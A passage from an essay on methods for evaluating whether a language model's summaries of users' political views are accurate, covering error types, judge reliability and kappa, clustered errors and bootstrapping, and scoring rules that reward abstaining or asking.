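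| Filling-in rate | 30/510 = 6% | 90/550 = 16% |

The most important result is the gap between the groups, which is 0.21 in precision, 0.16 in recall and 12 percentage points in reversals. The model does well when a user's opinions fit a bundle, and much worse when they don't. A model with a general problem reading messages might instead score 0.73 for everybody.

Reporting omissions and reversals separately also matters. The model omits or reverses 100 stances for the non-fitting users. Of these, 40 are omissions, which may be harmless in a short summary, and 60 are reversals, where the summary states the opposite of what the user said. A developer could raise recall by making summaries longer without correcting any reversals.

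Flattening needs its own score, because "supports nuclear power" has the right direction and could pass as correct even though it omits the user's condition. Suppose 120 of the 400 stances reported in the right direction came with a condition, and the model kept the condition in 90 cases. It flattened the other 30, or 25% of the 120. Researchers can score weakened stances the same way, for example when "way down" becomes "somewhat".

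Averaging usually appears in a claim about the whole person, such as "you're a moderate". Judges can check such a claim by measuring how far each of the person's answers is from the midpoint and averaging those distances. By that measure, the claim is wrong for Ruth but not for her neighbor, whose opinions are mild. A claim like "your views are mixed" would be true of Ruth, though not very informative.

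### When a filled-in claim is true

A filled-in claim counts as an error in this test even if the survey shows that the person holds the opinion. If the model tells both Ruth and Dale that they worry about new gun laws when neither has mentioned guns, both claims are unsupported guesses, even though the one about Dale happens to be correct.

Giving credit for lucky guesses would also distort the scores. Suppose the model fills in 30 claims for fitting users, of which 24 are true, and 90 for non-fitting users, of which 45 are true. Counting the true ones as correct would raise precision from 0.94 to 0.99 for the first group and from 0.73 to 0.81 for the second. The model would look almost perfect with fitting users, although it had made up 30 of their opinions. Training a model to raise this score would teach it to guess from the bundle.

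Users who fit a standard political category have little reason to complain about such guesses. Dale may not remember whether he mentioned guns, and a remark that matches his opinion can make him feel heard. Ruth is much more likely to notice a wrong guess. If developers rely on complaints or users' ratings, they will hear mostly from people whose views the model guessed wrong, and those people may be a small share of all users.

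The share of filled-in claims that are true is still worth recording as a separate figure and comparing with a simple baseline. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) used other respondents' answers as the baseline in *Probable but Not Valid*. They gave 14 models the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees, with facts such as age, education and position, and had the models estimate the probability of each possible answer to 68 questions about work. Every model predicted individuals' answers less accurately than the overall frequencies of other respondents' answers did. Even a statistical model fitted to the profiles improved on those frequencies by only 1.0%.

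Political opinions are probably easier to predict, at least from party or ideology, so the result may not carry over, but the comparison is still useful. If 60% of survey respondents oppose a policy, a model that guesses opposition for people it takes to be conservatives should be right more than 60% of the time. Otherwise, classifying them as conservatives has not made its guesses more accurate.

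### Who should judge

Users can compare a model's summary of their views with what they actually think, which nobody else can do. They can label each claim "I said this", "I think this but didn't say it", "I don't think this" or "I have no opinion". They can also say whether the whole summary sounds like them, which is hard to score claim by claim. But they may forget what they wrote, or accept an improved version of their argument as the original, so they should see their message next to the summary.

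Outside raters can better judge whether Ruth's words support a claim, because they have only her words. But they may make the same mistakes as the model. For example, a rater who expects opponents of immigration to dislike public insurance could wrongly conclude that Ruth does. Using raters with different politics, and having them list her stances before they see the model's output, would reduce this risk.

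A model can judge far more claims than people can, at much lower cost, but it may have learned the same associations as the model it is judging. It is reasonable to have outside raters check whether the text supports a sample of the claims, use a model to check the rest, and let the person whose views are being described decide whether the claims are true and recognizable.

### The ideological Turing test

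A well-known alternative tests whether someone can pass for a member of the other side. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed it in *The Ideological Turing Test* (Bet On It), which first appeared on Econlib in June 2011. Paul Krugman had said in an interview that liberals can explain what conservatives think, but conservatives can't do the same for liberals. To test this, Caplan suggested that he join five liberals with social science doctorates in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among libertarians.

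Anthropic wants Claude to be able to pass this kind of test by describing each side's views in terms that side would recognize and support. That's a good standard for explaining conservatism to a student, but a poor one for summarizing Ruth's views, because the voters judge whether someone sounds like a member of their group and she doesn't belong to one. If she entered the chat room as herself, conservatives might vote her out for supporting public insurance and liberals might vote her out for her view on immigration, so a model that imitated a typical conservative could do better on the test than she would.

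Style also affects who passes the test. Ilya Somin, a libertarian law blogger, tried to imitate a liberal, and more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), he blamed this partly on readers knowing who he was and partly on using too little aggressive rhetoric. In Bet On It's *How to Make Me Lose an Ideological Turing Test*, Caplan expected to struggle with moods such as ambivalence and with questions that depend on a group's current vocabulary. These factors have little to do with whether a summary gets someone's opinions right.

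An older experiment comes closer to asking people whether the views attributed to them are their own. In a later post, Econlib (2013), Caplan quotes an account of a 1972 study by Dawes, Singer and Lemons, who recruited students for and against the Vietnam War. Hawks and doves each wrote statements they thought a typical hawk and a typical dove would endorse. Other students then accepted or rejected the statements written for their own side. Hawks rejected as too extreme 16 of the 40 statements that doves had written for them, and doves rejected 9 of the 40 that hawks had written for them.

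Of 40 statements written by their own side, hawks rejected 11 as too extreme and doves rejected 8. Even people who shared a position and were trying to describe its typical supporter often wrote something that supporters wouldn't accept. A description can therefore describe a group fairly and still misstate the opinions of many of its members. Asking Ruth about her own summary avoids this problem because she doesn't have to be typical of any group.

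### How far to trust the judges

Researchers usually treat agreement between judges as evidence that their scores are meaningful. In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of individual judgments and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. Human raters in a similar exercise agreed with each other on 85%. The models agreed more often than the people did, but they could be making the same mistakes.

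High agreement is less impressive when one verdict is much more common than the other. If two judges each call 90% of answers even-handed at random, they will agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If judges agree on 92% of claims and would agree on 82% by chance, κ is 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement. Reversals are even rarer, making up 60 of the 1,060 claims in both groups in the worked example, so two judges who missed every reversal could still agree almost perfectly. Researchers should therefore report how often the judges agree on reversals.

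Judges can also interpret an instruction differently. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A judge could similarly accept a summary such as "You have thought carefully about immigration." The summary contains nothing false, but it doesn't report Ruth's stance, so the judge should record an omission.

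A model judge may be a poor substitute for the person who holds the view. Hall told Harrison in May 2025 that AI couldn't yet accurately predict users' perceptions of slant, and the automatic judge of deliberation summaries was only a rough guide to how well people felt represented. Models have improved since, so these comparisons are worth repeating. But even a better model has no access to an opinion that Ruth never wrote down.

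A modest human sample can correct a model judge's overall figures. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, recommend this kind of statistical calibration for studies that use simulated participants, and it can be adapted to judging:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all cases + (human rate − judge's rate on the checked sample)

Suppose a judge flags reversals in 9% of all stated stances. On a random sample that people also check, the judge flags 8% and the people flag 11%, so the corrected rate is 9 + (11 − 8) = 12%. Researchers should correct the rate separately for fitting and non-fitting users. A judge that shares the model's stereotypes may be accurate about Dale but miss reversals of Ruth's views, and a single correction for both groups would hide part of the gap between them.

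### Errors that come in clusters

The 60 reversals in the example could come from 60 users with one each or from 12 users with five each. The second pattern is plausible if a model first classifies a user as a type of person and then rewrites all of the user's views to match. The reversal rate is 12% either way, but the estimate is much less certain in the second case because it depends on only 12 people.

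If the errors were independent, the standard error would be √(0.12 × 0.88 / 500), or about 1.5 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 9% to 15%. If the model got either all or none of each user's stances backwards, the 500 stances from 100 users would carry only as much information as 100 independent stances, so the standard error would be about 3.2 points and the interval roughly 6% to 18%.

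A method called the bootstrap handles cases between these extremes. The researcher draws 100 users at random from the original 100, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and keeps all of each person's answers together. Repeating this many times shows how much the score varies. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė resampled whole respondents this way 200 times. For matched pairs, the researcher should draw whole pairs, so that Ruth and Dale stay together.

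The researcher should also publish how the errors are distributed across users. A model that gets one opinion wrong for most users who don't fit the standard categories probably needs to handle particular issues better. If it gets a few users completely wrong, the developer should look for what led the model to put them in a category, such as a single loaded word.

### Changed minds and missing opinions

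People don't always give the same answer twice. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which researchers built simulations of 1,000 people from long interviews and compared the simulations' survey answers with the people's own. They divided each simulation's accuracy by how consistently the person repeated their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeats 80% of their answers and the simulation matches 68%, the adjusted score is 0.68/0.80, or 85%. The study's average adjusted score on a general social survey was also 85%. A similar study of economic experiments found 88%.

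That adjustment makes sense for predicting what a person will answer, but it shouldn't excuse an error in reporting what they have already written. If Ruth clearly supported public insurance on Monday, a summary from that day saying she opposed it was wrong, even if she changes her mind by Friday. Her change of mind also doesn't make an accurate summary wrong. An assistant that repeats the accurate summary months later should date the opinion or ask whether she still holds it.

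A second survey is still useful because it shows which stances were firm. Researchers can calculate the scores once for all stated stances and again for only those that people repeated in the second survey. If the gap between Ruth's group and Dale's is smaller in the second calculation, some of the original gap may have come from unclear or weakly held opinions. Dividing every score by the person's consistency would be riskier, because if non-fitting users were less consistent, the adjustment could make the model's treatment of them look better than it was.

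Some participants will have no opinion on an issue, and researchers shouldn't record this as a middle answer. Answering a survey also leads some people to form an opinion. Collecting the message first would keep the survey from influencing it, though the message might then influence the survey answers. Half of the participants could take the survey first, and the other half could write the message first.

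### Credit for asking

A model could avoid reversals by ascribing nothing to anyone. Its recall would be zero, so the scores already penalize complete silence, but they don't yet reward a model for knowing when to hold back. One way to do this is to give 1 point for a correct claim, 0 for leaving a stance open, and −c for a wrong claim. If the model thinks a claim has probability p of being right, making the claim pays only when

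p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 3, the model should be more than 75% sure before attributing a view to a user. Ruth's vaguer remark in an earlier example, "Nobody should go broke because they got sick", made it about 63% likely that she supported public insurance. Attributing that view to her would have an expected score of 0.63 − 3 × 0.37 = −0.48, so the model should leave her view open or ask.

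A model should lose some points for asking a question, because users don't want to be questioned before every answer. If the penalty is 0.2 points and Ruth's reply makes her view clear, asking scores 0.8, far better than guessing. For her clear sentence about tax-funded insurance, where the probability was 97%, reporting her view has an expected score of 0.88, so asking would be slightly worse. Test designers can choose the exact penalties, but they should set them before running the test.

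These points apply only to issues that a user has raised. Ruth has written nothing about guns, so "You haven't said what you think about gun laws" is the correct output, however confident the model is. If the model needs her view to answer, it can ask. The researcher can then supply her reply from the survey or, better, let her reply herself, and score the views the model ascribes to her afterwards. A model that asks a good question but still reports the usual bundle of views should get no credit for asking.
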